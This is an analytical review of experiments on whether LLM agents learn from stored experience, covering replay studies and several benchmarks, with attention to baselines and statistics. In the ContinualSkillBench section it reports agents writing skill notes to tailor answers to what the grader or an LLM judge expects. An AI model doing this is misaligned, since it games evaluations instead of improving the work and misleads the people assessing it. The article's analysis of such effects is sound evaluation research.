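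The comparison also uses the best of three replay sizes for each level of difficulty. This exaggerates the benefit, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If each level had a third of the 500 tasks and the scores varied independently, picking the best of three would add about three points even if replay did nothing.

Using eight examples at every level avoids this problem. Success then rises by 5 points on easy tasks, falls by 2 on medium ones and rises by 13 on hard ones. With groups of the same assumed size, the difference between the gains on easy and hard tasks is about one standard error. Replay may well help on hard tasks, but the evidence that it helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones is weak.

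The knowledge-graph results point the other way. These are the success rates by the number of actions in the correct solution:

| Actions needed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 48% | 52% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| 16 examples | 84% | 72% | 78% | 44% | 14% | 8% | 8% | 17% |

Replay raised success by 36 percentage points on two-action tasks and by four on seven-action tasks. The percentages are consistent with a test of 50 tasks at each length except the longest, which would have 46. If so, the agent solved two more seven-action tasks with replay than without it.

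For six actions, success was 14% with no examples, 30% with one, 10% with four and 14% with 16. Reporting only the best replay size can therefore be misleading. Here it would show a gain of 16 points, even though the largest replay size gave no gain.

Here too, it is unclear which model was used. The scores without examples average 26%, close to Llama-3.1-8B's 28% in the main results. But the scores with 16 examples average 41%, and Llama-3.1-8B ran out of memory with 16 examples in the main results. In the voting experiment, it scored 32% with 16 examples in one prompt.

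The two sets of results conflict less than the labels "easy" and "hard" suggest. Without replay, the agent completed 49% of the hard database tasks and about the same share of the shortest knowledge-graph tasks, and replay helped substantially on both. It helped little on the longest knowledge-graph tasks, where the agent almost always failed.

Errors that accumulate over a long task can explain only part of that failure. If every action had the same independent chance of being right, the scores would mean that replay raised this chance from 69% to 92% on two-action tasks, but only from 63% to 70% on seven-action tasks. The same rough calculation gave equal improvements at both lengths in Huang and colleagues' household tasks.

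Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker benefit to longer prompts, which contain more irrelevant text and may overflow the context window. The choice of examples may also contribute. Because the harness replays only successes, most of its examples come from tasks the agent finds easy. Without replay, the agent succeeded on about 104 tasks, estimated from its success rates. Of these, 78 were tasks of two to four actions and only 11 were tasks of seven or more. If the stream mixes task lengths, an agent facing a long task will therefore see mostly short examples, which may not show how to plan a longer search.

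### What happens when a test leaves out simple tasks

The operating-system results come only from complex tasks, those with nine to twelve commands. Zheng and colleagues dropped simple tasks (one to four commands) and intermediate tasks (five to eight) after preliminary tests showed that replay helped little on them.

This makes the test more sensitive, because tasks where experience makes no difference can't show which replay methods work better. But it also makes the measured benefit larger than it would be across operating-system tasks in general. Suppose replay adds seven points on complex tasks, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B at its best, and nothing on the other two kinds. With equal numbers of each, the average gain would be 2.3 points.

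The selection also makes it impossible to tell from the final results how the benefit changes with difficulty. The agent might have improved little on simple tasks because it already solved most of them, or because the examples didn't help with the ones it failed. The paper doesn't give the preliminary scores that could distinguish between these explanations.

### A rerun that counts the cost

*LIMBO* (Sharma, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reran the database and operating-system tasks, averaging three runs of each condition. It used small or old models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini), so it shows whether the earlier results can be repeated, but not whether they hold for stronger models.

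Llama-3.1-8B did repeat its large gain on the database tasks, rising from 20.8% to 70.0% success with 16 examples. Qwen2.5-7B again gained very little. Eight examples raised its success from 73.0% to 74.5% and made the run 3.6 times as expensive. Using 16 added another 0.35 points, fewer than two tasks in 500, and multiplied the cost by a further 1.7.

In the rerun on the operating-system tasks, putting one example in the prompt worked better than any other fixed number tested. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 46.4% to 51.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the original experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had done best with four to 16 examples.

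Sharma and colleagues argue that a harness should decide how much experience to use for each task. Their system, also called LIMBO, can include no old trajectories, the most recent ones, compressed ones or the most relevant ones. It also sets how much computation the agent may use. For each option it calculates

score = p − 0.5c + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and chooses the option with the highest score. Here p is the predicted chance of success and c is the predicted cost as a share of the highest cost so far. The last term is a bonus for options that the system hasn't tried much on similar tasks. In it, x is a list of 12 facts about the task and recent results, A summarises the tasks on which the system has already tried the option, and α sets how much it explores. After each task, the system updates its predictions from the outcome, without changing the language model.

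Suppose adding trajectories would raise the predicted cost from 20% to 80% of the maximum. Without the bonus, the system would add them only if they raised the predicted chance of success by more than 30 percentage points.

The system learned to use experience mainly where it helped. On the database tasks, it left out old trajectories about 78% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini, but retrieved relevant ones for about 85% of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with always using 16 examples, it cost 83% less with Qwen2.5-7B and scored within half a point, at 74.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it cost 54% less but scored 3.8 points lower.

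These savings come both from choosing when to use experience and from limiting the length of the agent's answers. Sharma and colleagues set the number of examples the system could retrieve to eight for database tasks and one for operating-system tasks, based on what had worked best with fixed replay, so the system didn't learn that number entirely by itself.

When Sharma and colleagues reran group voting, it was less accurate and more expensive than LIMBO in all four settings they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B on the database tasks, it scored about 40%, which was 26 points below LIMBO and far below the 75% that Zheng and colleagues reported with 16 groups. The rerun used only one voting configuration, which may not match the best one in the original.

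### One easy task or six?

The fixed-replay runs in both of these experiments used the agent's most recent successes, regardless of their similarity to the next task. Huang and colleagues chose related tasks and still found an early plateau. They ran Qwen3.8-Flash in two harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, and gave the agents zero to six basic household tasks before an advanced one. The agents received either full trajectories or a skill summary.

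Experience from the first basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%. As more tasks were added, scores rose and fell without a clear trend in either harness, with either form of experience. Huang and colleagues conclude that current agents can't extract enough distinct information from further examples.

The extra examples may also have added little new information. Every basic task follows the same pattern of looking, walking and operating, so one example may be enough to learn it. To separate these explanations, experimenters could choose basic tasks that each teach a different skill, then test agents on a task that needs all of them. If agents still did no better with four examples than with one, the problem would be how they use experience.

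The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. If there were 100 advanced tasks, the difference between two scores near 35% would have a standard error of nearly seven points. An agent that gained two points from each basic task after the first would score ten points higher after six basic tasks than after one, but comparing those two scores would often fail to detect the gain. A large benefit is less likely, because none of the four curves rose consistently.

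### When longer prompts start to hurt

In some experiments, scores peak at a certain number of examples and then fall. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that installs what a piece of software needs to run. It succeeded on 68.75% of tasks with five retrieved experiences, 75.00% with ten, 74.11% with 15 and 71.43% with 20. These percentages fit a test of 112 tasks, of which the agent would have solved 77, 84, 83 and 80. If so, the rise was seven tasks and the fall was four, and chance could easily produce both.

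The decline seems to depend on the form of the experience. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) compares raw trajectories with short lessons that the agent draws from them. Retrieving more raw trajectories could make results worse once the prompt became very long and noisy. The lessons gave better results with fewer tokens, especially in a simulated online shop.

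*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* likewise reports higher success with short pieces of advice than with trajectories, regardless of the number of experiences. The advantage was 5.5% on one group of tasks with about 20 experiences, and 23.8% on a group of search tasks with 40. With 40 experiences, the trajectories were close to the length at which the model started to handle its prompt less well. More advice didn't always help either, since the agent did best with 20 pieces.

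Shorter records let a harness add more experience to the prompt before the additions hurt performance, but they don't guarantee that more experience helps. A prompt with room for only a few trajectories could hold hundreds of lessons, yet most of them might be irrelevant to the task.

### Do stronger models keep improving?

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers wrote 20 text games with rules that players can't guess from ordinary knowledge. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. An agent plays the five hardest games for ten rounds each and the other 15 for five rounds each. It receives a score after every round, and 100 is the best score the researchers could prove or estimate to be possible.

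Li and colleagues measured learning by subtracting the average score in the first two or three rounds from the average in the last two or three. In the OpenCode coding harness, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points, GPT-6 Astra 23.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max 25.2. Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code. In a simpler setup that wiped the model's memory between rounds, Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points.

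These agents appear to have kept learning after the first round. The published figures for the average rise in score per round allow a rough check. If all the improvement had come in one jump after the first round, the four models with the highest peak scores in OpenCode would have needed average jumps of 86 to 101 points in the ten-round games to match both their gains and their rises per round. Their peak scores across all the games averaged only 73 to 80, so at least some of the improvement must have come later.

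Two games show how this can happen. In a game about rescuing passengers, Claude Opus 5 failed at first, then pieced together evidence from documents and several characters, and scored 100 in rounds nine and ten. In another, it had to predict the outputs of an unknown machine. In round four, it started writing programs to search for the machine's rule, and it scored 100 in that round and the next.

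An agent can also stop improving while there is still plenty to learn. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Opus 5 with a harness called EvoTest scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The agent had tried one advanced combination, which failed, and EvoTest then instructed it never to try any others. An agent that had learned everything useful could produce the same curve, so a plateau alone doesn't show that more experience would be worthless.

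Keeping a full history preserves the evidence against such a rule, but the overall advantage was small. Averaged over three models, agents with full histories gained 11.4 points and agents that wrote themselves lessons with Reflexion gained 10.0, a difference well within the variation between repeated trials. Full histories also used many more tokens (3.5 million per round with Opus 5, compared with about 0.5 million for Reflexion), and the harness had to drop the oldest rounds when the history no longer fitted in the prompt.

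The plateau therefore doesn't hold for every kind of experience, but these games don't test moving from easy tasks to hard ones. In half of them, the agent replays exactly the same game. In the other half, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules stay the same, which is closer to using old experience on a new task. Li and colleagues found that over ten rounds, Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per round in the changing games and 4.1 in the identical ones. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per round in the changing games and 4.9 in the identical ones. Both models kept benefiting from further rounds, but Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast when it could no longer repeat what had worked before.

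## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

Experimenters can separate learning from prior ability by measuring an agent's gain, which is its score in a stateful run minus its score in a stateless run. On Continual Learning Bench, which uses this method, the best of 12 systems achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Gain measures learning much better than a raw score does, but it can still be wrong. For example, an unusually bad stateless run can inflate it.

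### Why falling scores can hide learning

When tasks get harder, an agent can learn a lot and still score lower on each new task. The table shows invented scores for four tasks of rising difficulty, each with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Stateless score | Stateful score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

By the last task, stored experience raised the agent's score from 0.2 to 0.5, even though its stateful scores fell over the sequence. Someone who saw only the stateful scores would think the agent was getting worse. It is just as easy to see learning where there is none, because scores also rise when tasks get easier.

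Asawa and colleagues call the score on a task its reward. For task t, they define

gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t)

and for a whole stream,

normalised gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

Normalised gain is the mean gain on a stream divided by the largest gain possible, like the "share of room" used earlier for household tasks. In the invented example, the mean rewards are 0.65 and 0.5, so the mean gain is 0.15. The agent could have gained at most 0.5, so its normalised gain is 0.15/0.5, or 30%. This division also lets researchers average results across tasks with very different scales, such as poker winnings and the accuracy of sales forecasts.

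The gain could rise over the sequence because the agent learns more as it gains experience, or because later tasks leave it more room to improve (0.8 points on task 4, compared with 0.2 on task 1). To separate these explanations, experimenters could give another copy of the agent task 4 straight after task 1. If that copy also gained about 0.3 points, tasks 2 and 3 would have added little or nothing to the original agent's gain on task 4.

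### How Continual Learning Bench works

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, has one stream of tasks in each of six domains:

- fixing 19 issues in two software projects
- mapping the radio channels in use from 90 scans
- estimating patients' survival from 20 sets of clinical data
- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits
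- making 12 sales forecasts for a furniture retailer.

The tasks in each stream vary in difficulty but are not ordered from easy to hard. Each task appears in both the stateful and the stateless run, so a hard task lowers both scores.

Asawa and colleagues set three criteria for including a stream. Systems must start well below the maximum, with a gap that general training alone can't close. The tasks must share a hidden structure that an agent can discover and use, such as the habits of a poker opponent. Earlier tasks must also provide information that helps with later ones, such as error messages or test results.

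These criteria rule out using a series of questions from an existing exam. Asawa and colleagues give the example of the mathematics competition AIME, where solving the first problem probably won't help much with the second. Two or three experts in each domain also checked that the tasks were realistic and that a system with memory should improve at them.

The radio stream meets the headroom criterion almost perfectly. After each scan, the agent reports which parts of the band contain transmitters, including any that are currently silent. An agent that sees only the latest scan can't know about the silent ones. In the stateless runs, all 12 systems scored 19.76 out of 90, so a stronger model had no advantage without memory. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 when it kept its full history.

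The software stream meets the criterion less well. Stateless scores there ranged from 5.9 to 10.0 out of 19, so prior ability still made a large difference. Both projects are public, and some models may have seen their code in training.

### Forty questions about an unknown database

The database contains Amazon reviews of products in three categories and is deliberately confusing. Reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, where a column called vrf marks verified purchases. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent is told none of this and has to discover it by sending queries.

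It may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question before answering. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer earns nothing. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers the table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. One that has to rediscover them might need three and earn 0.80, so memory would be worth 0.13 on this question.

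After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so old queries still run without errors and return outdated prices. Another table loses some of its rows and gets a new name ending in "legacy", and a new table replaces it. According to Asawa and colleagues, the harness notifies the agent of the migration and of its wrong answers, but the agent has to work out which of its old facts are still true.

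Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this stream, with a total reward of 22.053 out of 40. Its gain was 13.853, so its stateless total was 8.2. Normalised gain is the same whether we use totals or averages:

13.853 / (40 − 8.2) = 43.6%

### What the leaderboard shows

Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system five times on every stream, usually shuffling the tasks within each phase. They ran Codex only once because of the cost. The table shows seven of the 12 systems. "Full history" means the harness keeps everything in the prompt for as long as it fits. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task.

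| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
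| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |

Normalised gain compares each system with its own stateless run. Normalised reward compares every system with the same reference, the stateless score of GPT-5.4 in the full-history setup, so it reflects both learning and prior ability.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support this for only some of those systems. With GPT-5.4, ACE had less than half the gain of full history and cost more than three times as much. Mem0 had practically the same gain as full history at the same cost, although its reward was five points lower. Even the difference between ACE and full history is only slightly larger than its margin of error, because the full-history result has a 95% confidence interval of ±9 points.

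Gains also differ widely between domains, which the overall averages don't show. Based on the published totals, the top system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history, had normalised gains of 71% in sales forecasting, 23% to 25% in the database, radio and software streams, 7% in patient survival and 3% in poker. The 12 sales forecasts therefore account for almost half of its average gain.

These models are several generations old. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different averages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history and Claude Code both averaged 24.1%. Newer models may learn considerably more. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

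### When gain misleads

An agent can have a large gain because its stateless run scores very low. In the database stream, the top system's stateless reward often fell to zero while its stateful reward stayed above a minimum level. Asawa and colleagues note that this gain comes from failures in the stateless baseline, not from rising stateful scores.

This can still be real learning, as in the invented example, where the agent's experience prevented a steeper fall. However, a reward of zero can mean that the agent gave a wrong answer, ran out of time or used up its queries. Suppose an agent needs 16 queries to answer a question without its notes and 8 with them. It would score 0 without the notes and 0.47 with them, although it could find the answer either way. Reporting correct answers and query counts separately would show what the agent had learned.

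The reset itself could also make the baseline fail. If a harness needs a notes file and the reset deletes it, the stateless agent might fail for a technical reason, and the gap between the two runs would look like learning. The first task of a stream can be used to check for this, because neither agent has any experience yet and the average gain should be close to zero.

A weak starting point can also make a system look good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad ranked sixth of 12 by gain but tenth by reward. According to the published totals, almost all of this discrepancy comes from the patient-survival stream, where the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients. The score measures how much better these estimates are than giving every group the study's overall survival rate. A negative score means they are worse.

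The notepad system scored −1.58 in its stateless run and −0.78 in its stateful runs, where the maximum was about 3.24. Its gain was therefore positive, at 16% of the gap between its stateless score and the maximum, but it still did worse than the simple guess, with a normalised reward of −79% on this stream. On the other five streams, the two measures were close, with normalised reward averaging 20.0% and normalised gain averaging 18.6%.

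Asawa and colleagues accept that a system can get a good gain by starting out weak, and recommend looking at gain, reward and cost together. (They also split gain into stability and plasticity, roughly the use of old knowledge and adaptation to new information.)

Normalised gain magnifies losses for agents that start with high scores. If stored experience lowers an agent's average from 0.9 to 0.8, its normalised gain is −100%, because it had only 0.1 left to gain. A drop of the same size from 0.2 to 0.1 gives −12.5%. When results are averaged across streams, one such loss on an easy stream could cancel large gains on others, so evaluations should report both raw and normalised gains.

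### Finding out why an agent didn't learn

An agent may show zero gain because the tasks had little in common, because it missed what they shared, or because it noticed but failed to act on it. The gain alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with seven text games in which the experimenter decides exactly what the games in a sequence share.

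In one test, the agent plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. After each guess, it is told whether the target is higher or lower. It isn't told that every target comes from a small fixed set of numbers, such as 137 and 793. At first, the best approach is binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. Once the agent has seen the same numbers repeatedly, it should try those first.

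The experimenter can change one part of the setup at a time. A wider range makes each round harder, and a larger set of targets makes the pattern harder to spot. The instructions can leave out the pattern, hint that one may exist, or explain it fully. The feedback after each round can show only whether it succeeded or always reveal the right answer.

Changing the instructions helps to show why an agent fails to improve. If it improves only when the instructions explain the pattern, it can use the pattern but did not find it. If it doesn't improve even with the explanation, the problem is how it uses what it knows.

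Mittal and colleagues found failures of both kinds in three models that are now old. In one sequence, the target was always 592, 781 or 926, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still started with binary search in round nine. An agent that knew the three numbers could guess 781 first and need at most two guesses, while binary search over 1,000 numbers takes about nine on average.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing with a much wider range, observed that all earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but still opened with 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. In some other games, a full explanation of the pattern made scores worse. For example, agents choosing the best of a series of candidates sometimes accepted one too early. These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it happens with current models.

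### Swapping one agent for another

An agent may fail to improve because its early actions didn't reveal the pattern, or because it made poor use of what they revealed. Mittal and colleagues separate these by having one agent play the first K rounds and another take over with the full history. The score for the later rounds is

R(A → B) = sum of B's rewards in rounds K + 1 to N

where A is the first agent, B is the second and N is the number of rounds. Changing A while keeping B the same shows which agent gathers more useful evidence. Changing B while keeping A the same shows which agent makes better use of it.

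One experiment compared two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one trained on sequences of ten related games and the other on single games. Both had fixed weights during the test. In number guessing, one version played the early rounds, and then either version played the later rounds with that history. Given the same history, the sequence-trained version scored 13% to 30% more in the later rounds than the single-game version. When the sequence-trained version played the early rounds instead of the single-game version, whichever version took over scored about 1% to 17% more. The sequence-trained version's advantage therefore seems to have come more from using the evidence than from gathering it.

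Greater initial skill at the game is unlikely to be the main reason one version did better in the later rounds, because the published averages imply that both versions scored about the same in round one, roughly 0.36 and 0.35.

Even with full control over what the games share, an agent may improve without learning what they share. The reward for a correct guess is 1 minus 0.02 for each guess used. Binary search never needs more than 14 guesses for a range of 10,000 numbers, so an agent that used it correctly and learned nothing would score at least 0.72 every time. The sequence-trained model's score rose from about 0.36 in the first round to 0.63 in the last. It could have improved that much by getting better at searching, without noticing that the targets repeated. Ten rounds with unrelated targets would show how much of the improvement depended on the pattern.

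LatentGym's own measure of improvement is the change in score from the first round to the last, with no stateless run for comparison. Mittal and colleagues warn that a low first-round score inflates this measure. In one set of Hangman games, the untrained model's score rose by 88% and the sequence-trained model's by 30%, but the trained model had the higher final score, 0.70 compared with 0.60.

### The controls a sound test needs

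Four controls would rule out most of the other explanations for a gain:

1. A stateless run with the same model, harness, tasks and budgets.
2. A run in which the agent has an equal amount of experience from unrelated tasks.
3. Equal feedback in every run.
4. Several repetitions of every run, including the stateless one.

The stateless run is the most basic of these, and even large tests sometimes leave it out, as *Continual Learning Exam* does.

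A control with unrelated experience matters because almost any record of earlier work might help. It can show the agent what a valid action looks like, or that it should keep trying after an error. Huang and colleagues found that related trajectories raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-Flash in Hermes from 8% to 44%, but they did not include this control. If equally long trajectories from a text game about trading had raised it to 20%, then 12 of the 36 points would have come from having any experience at all, and 24 from experience of housework. Shu and colleagues' naive streams, in which earlier tasks may offer nothing reusable, are a looser version of this control.

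Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, come closer to it. Their agents build machine-learning models in a series of tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. All five stateful agents found good solutions sooner on average than their stateless versions. The average advantage was 24.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, but only 1.2 points at the deadline.

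A stateful agent in this test keeps its old code and files as well as its ideas, so it could have been faster just because it had less to write. Comparing it with a stateless run alone could not have separated the effect of the insights from the benefit of continuing in the same session, so Qin and colleagues also tested agents with insights that matched the task, with shuffled insights and with no memory. Matching insights changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final results.

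Feedback needs its own control because a stateless agent forgets any feedback it receives after a task, along with everything else. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in their test combines the effects of retaining context, receiving feedback and maintaining a set of skills. If an agent sees the correct answer after every task, it may improve because of those answers rather than its own attempts. A second stateful run without the answers would show how much they contributed. The stateful and stateless agents should also get the same error messages and number of attempts within each task.

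Stateless baselines are often run fewer times than the stateful systems compared with them. Asawa and colleagues ran most stateful systems five times but each stateless baseline only once, reasoning that task order can't affect an agent that remembers nothing. But a language model's answers also vary by chance. In poker, GPT-5.4's stateless winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds (the game's larger forced bet) across four setups that differ mainly in how they handle memory. With full history, its gain was −38 against a baseline of 134. Against the lowest of the four baselines, the gain would have been +15. The sign of the poker result therefore depends on a single baseline run, although the effect on the model's overall average is only about one point because the maximum in poker is so high.

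The margins of error for gain in the results for each domain also leave out this variation. If single stateful and stateless runs vary equally, with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the gain is

√(σ²/5 + σ²) ≈ 1.10σ

The published margins include only the first part, which gives 0.45σ, so the true standard error would be about 2.4 times as large. Running each version three times would also take six runs and would reduce the true standard error to 0.82σ.

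## What does an agent take from its earlier solutions?

An agent that scores higher on hard tasks may have learned a reusable skill from its earlier solutions, but it may also have picked up a rule of the simulator, the answer format the grader accepts, or a fact it can copy. Current tests mostly can't distinguish between these. A single rule could explain much of the gain in EmbodiedCLBench, and part of the gain in ContinualSkillBench seems to come from learning the answer format.

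### Four explanations for a gain

Each explanation makes a different prediction about harder tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Example | When it should help with a harder task |
|---|---|---|
| A reusable skill | Gripping a ring by its rim | When the task needs that procedure, even with new objects |
| A rule of the environment | Looking at an object before walking to it | On any task in the same environment |
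| The answer format | Giving only the letter of the chosen answer | When the grader expects the same format |
| A fact | The name of the table that lists electronics reviews | Only when the task needs that fact and it is still true |

The explanations also differ in how soon the benefit should level off. One solved task can reveal a rule or a format, so further tasks would add little, whereas skills and facts can accumulate because each new task may supply another. In EmbodiedCLBench, the benefit plateaus after one example, which fits a rule better than a growing set of skills, although a single skill shared by every task would produce the same plateau.

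An agent's records often mix all four. In ContinualSkillBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote itself a skill file for answering patients' questions. The file contains a procedure for drafting advice, a warning to save a first draft early because some turns get cut off, the structure of the output file, and vaccination schedules for several countries. If the agent does better after reading it, any of these parts could be the reason.

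### A rule hidden in the household tasks

Huang and colleagues analysed which options Qwen3.8-Flash chose in all four harnesses. As the agents gained experience, their share of invalid actions fell by 13% to 20%, their share of detours rose by 3% to 8%, and their share of best choices also rose. If these figures are percentage points, the share of best choices rose by 5 to 17 points, because the three shares add up to 100%.

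A change of that size could account for a large gain in success. In the simple step-budget model described earlier, raising an agent's accuracy from 72% to 85% lifts its success rate on a twelve-step task from 8% to 40%.

If the agents had learned the simulator's hidden rule (look, approach, operate), we would expect them to take fewer invalid actions. One solved basic task shows the rule twice. In the film-night task, for example, the agent follows it first for the ceiling light and then for the media cabinet.

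An agent that knew this rule could reject about 90% of the invalid options in the three complete tasks printed in the paper, without knowing anything else about the house. Those tasks have 24 steps and 48 invalid options in total. Of the invalid options, 28 skip a stage of the rule, such as switching off the light from across the room, and 15 repeat a stage that the agent has already completed.

The rule also identifies the correct option in 19 of the 24 steps, because only one option is the right kind of action for that stage. The five exceptions are all in the bedtime task. In four of them, the agent has to choose which object to look at next, and in the fifth, whether to dim or brighten the lamp. The agent can make these choices from the wording of the request, which specifies a dimmer lamp and lists the four goals in the same order as the shortest path.

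Learning this rule could therefore explain much of the gain in EmbodiedCLBench. This explanation is an inference from the design and the error analysis. Huang and colleagues did not test it, and they interpret the gain as evidence that agents recombine skills.

Two tests would help to decide:

1. Put a solved but unrelated task from the same simulator in the prompt, with different objects and different operations. If the agent mainly learns the rule, it should gain almost as much as it does from a related task.
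2. State the rule in the zero-shot prompt. If the agent then does nearly as well as it does with trajectories, the rule accounts for most of the gain.

Huang and colleagues report neither test. An easier check would be to read the agents' skill summaries and see whether those that state the rule lead to more successes than those that don't.

### Similar tests with a simulated robot

In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran close equivalents of both tests in a simulator where robot arms handle objects. Their agent uses GPT-6 Astra to write short programs that move the arms. It practises each task in one scene and saves two kinds of file: skills (reusable code) and lessons (notes on when an action works and how it can fail). Fresh agents then attempt tasks in new scenes with these files but no other record of the practice.

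On 12 tasks, files from the same task raised the success rate by 21.4 percentage points, files from a related task by 14.7 points, and files from a deliberately mismatched task by 16.7 points. The gain from mismatched files was more than three quarters of the gain from same-task files. Li and colleagues suggest that agents reused general habits, such as moving in small steps and checking that the gripper still holds the object.

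However, two of the 12 tasks account for over 90% of the gain from mismatched files. In one, the agent stacked blocks using files from "swap T", and in the other it performed "swap T" using files from block stacking. Both tasks seem to involve moving objects around a table, so the files may be less mismatched than labeled. Each task also had only about five scenes, so the small advantage of mismatched files over related ones is weak evidence that mismatched files work better.

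The researchers also gave agents a guide to each task's rules and how to do it. Across all 42 tasks, the guide raised the average success rate without practice from 8.5% to 13.4%. Practice added 21.7 percentage points whether or not the agents had the guide. This suggests that practice didn't mainly teach them what was in the guide, since it should then have added less once they had it.

Rules and skills can also depend on each other. In a task called "press by number", agents succeeded in none of the five scenes with practice alone, one with the guide alone, and all five with both.

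These results don't settle the question for EmbodiedCLBench. A robot that knows it should pick up a ring can still miss it, whereas an agent choosing from four written options never fails to carry out a valid choice. Knowing the rules should therefore explain more of the gain in the household test than it does with the robot.

The robot experiment also has clearer examples of what agents reuse. In one game of tic-tac-toe, an agent without practice kept lifting an empty gripper and first held a ring after 367 actions. An agent with a saved routine for gripping the rim first held one after 38, so the routine looks like a reusable skill. In another task, the agent has to watch a demonstration and then sort objects in the same order. An agent without practice started moving before the demonstration had finished, and failed. The next agent had a saved lesson to wait, and it succeeded. The order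 differed from the one in the practice scene, so the agent could not have copied it from there.

An agent can even learn something useful from a task it never solves. GPT-6 Astra ran 100 programs while practising how to pick objects from a conveyor belt. It never completed the task, but it worked out how to track and grip a moving object. With the files from this practice, agents succeeded in two of five new scenes, compared with none before.

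### Learning what the grader accepts

In ContinualSkillBench, agents see feedback from the grader after each task, so they can learn the grader's criteria as well as how to do the work. In the ordered runs, they keep this feedback along with their history and a library of skills they have written. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, which are all old models now.

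The ordered runs had higher raw reward, the average score over all 100 tasks, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. Across all 15, raw reward rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Healthcare accounted for more than half of this improvement, with an average gain of 0.19, compared with 0.04 across the other four subjects.

On healthcare tasks where the answer must match the reference exactly, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.321 in the isolated run to 0.857 in the ordered run. These scores are consistent with 9 and 24 passes out of 28 tasks. The 15 extra passes would make up nearly two thirds of the model's total gain in healthcare.

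An exact-match grader can reject a medically correct answer. If the answer key lists the letter C, an agent that names the right treatment instead gets no credit. GPT-5.3-Codex may have learned the required format from the feedback, which would explain how it improved so much without any change to its weights. But it may also have learned some medicine, or learned to check its answers more carefully.

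Experimenters could find out by stating the exact format in the isolated run, or by regrading the isolated answers with a grader that ignores format. If most of the 15 answers were then marked correct, the agent would have learned how to present its answers. Guan and colleagues report neither check.

The skills that agents wrote show that the agents do pay attention to the grader. GPT-5.3-Codex's skill for reading financial tables includes sensible checks of units and years, but also an instruction to match the style that the judge probably expects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its healthcare file that answers should cover several aspects because a language model may grade them against a list of criteria. Neither file is about the exact-match healthcare tasks, so they show only that agents do learn about the grader.

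Learning a format can be useful, since clients and employers also want work in a particular form. But it would not make an agent better at diagnosing a harder case, and the benefit could disappear if the grader changed.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the skill library itself helped. They ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare with the history and feedback but no library. The scores below are averages over the six model-domain combinations, counting only tasks where the agent produced a valid output in every condition.

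| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (isolated runs) | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and a skill library | 0.582 |

The skill library added nothing on average. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored 0.857 on the exact-match healthcare tasks without the library, so the jump on those tasks did not depend on saving skills to it. Healthcare again accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain from history and feedback.

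### Full trajectories or summaries?

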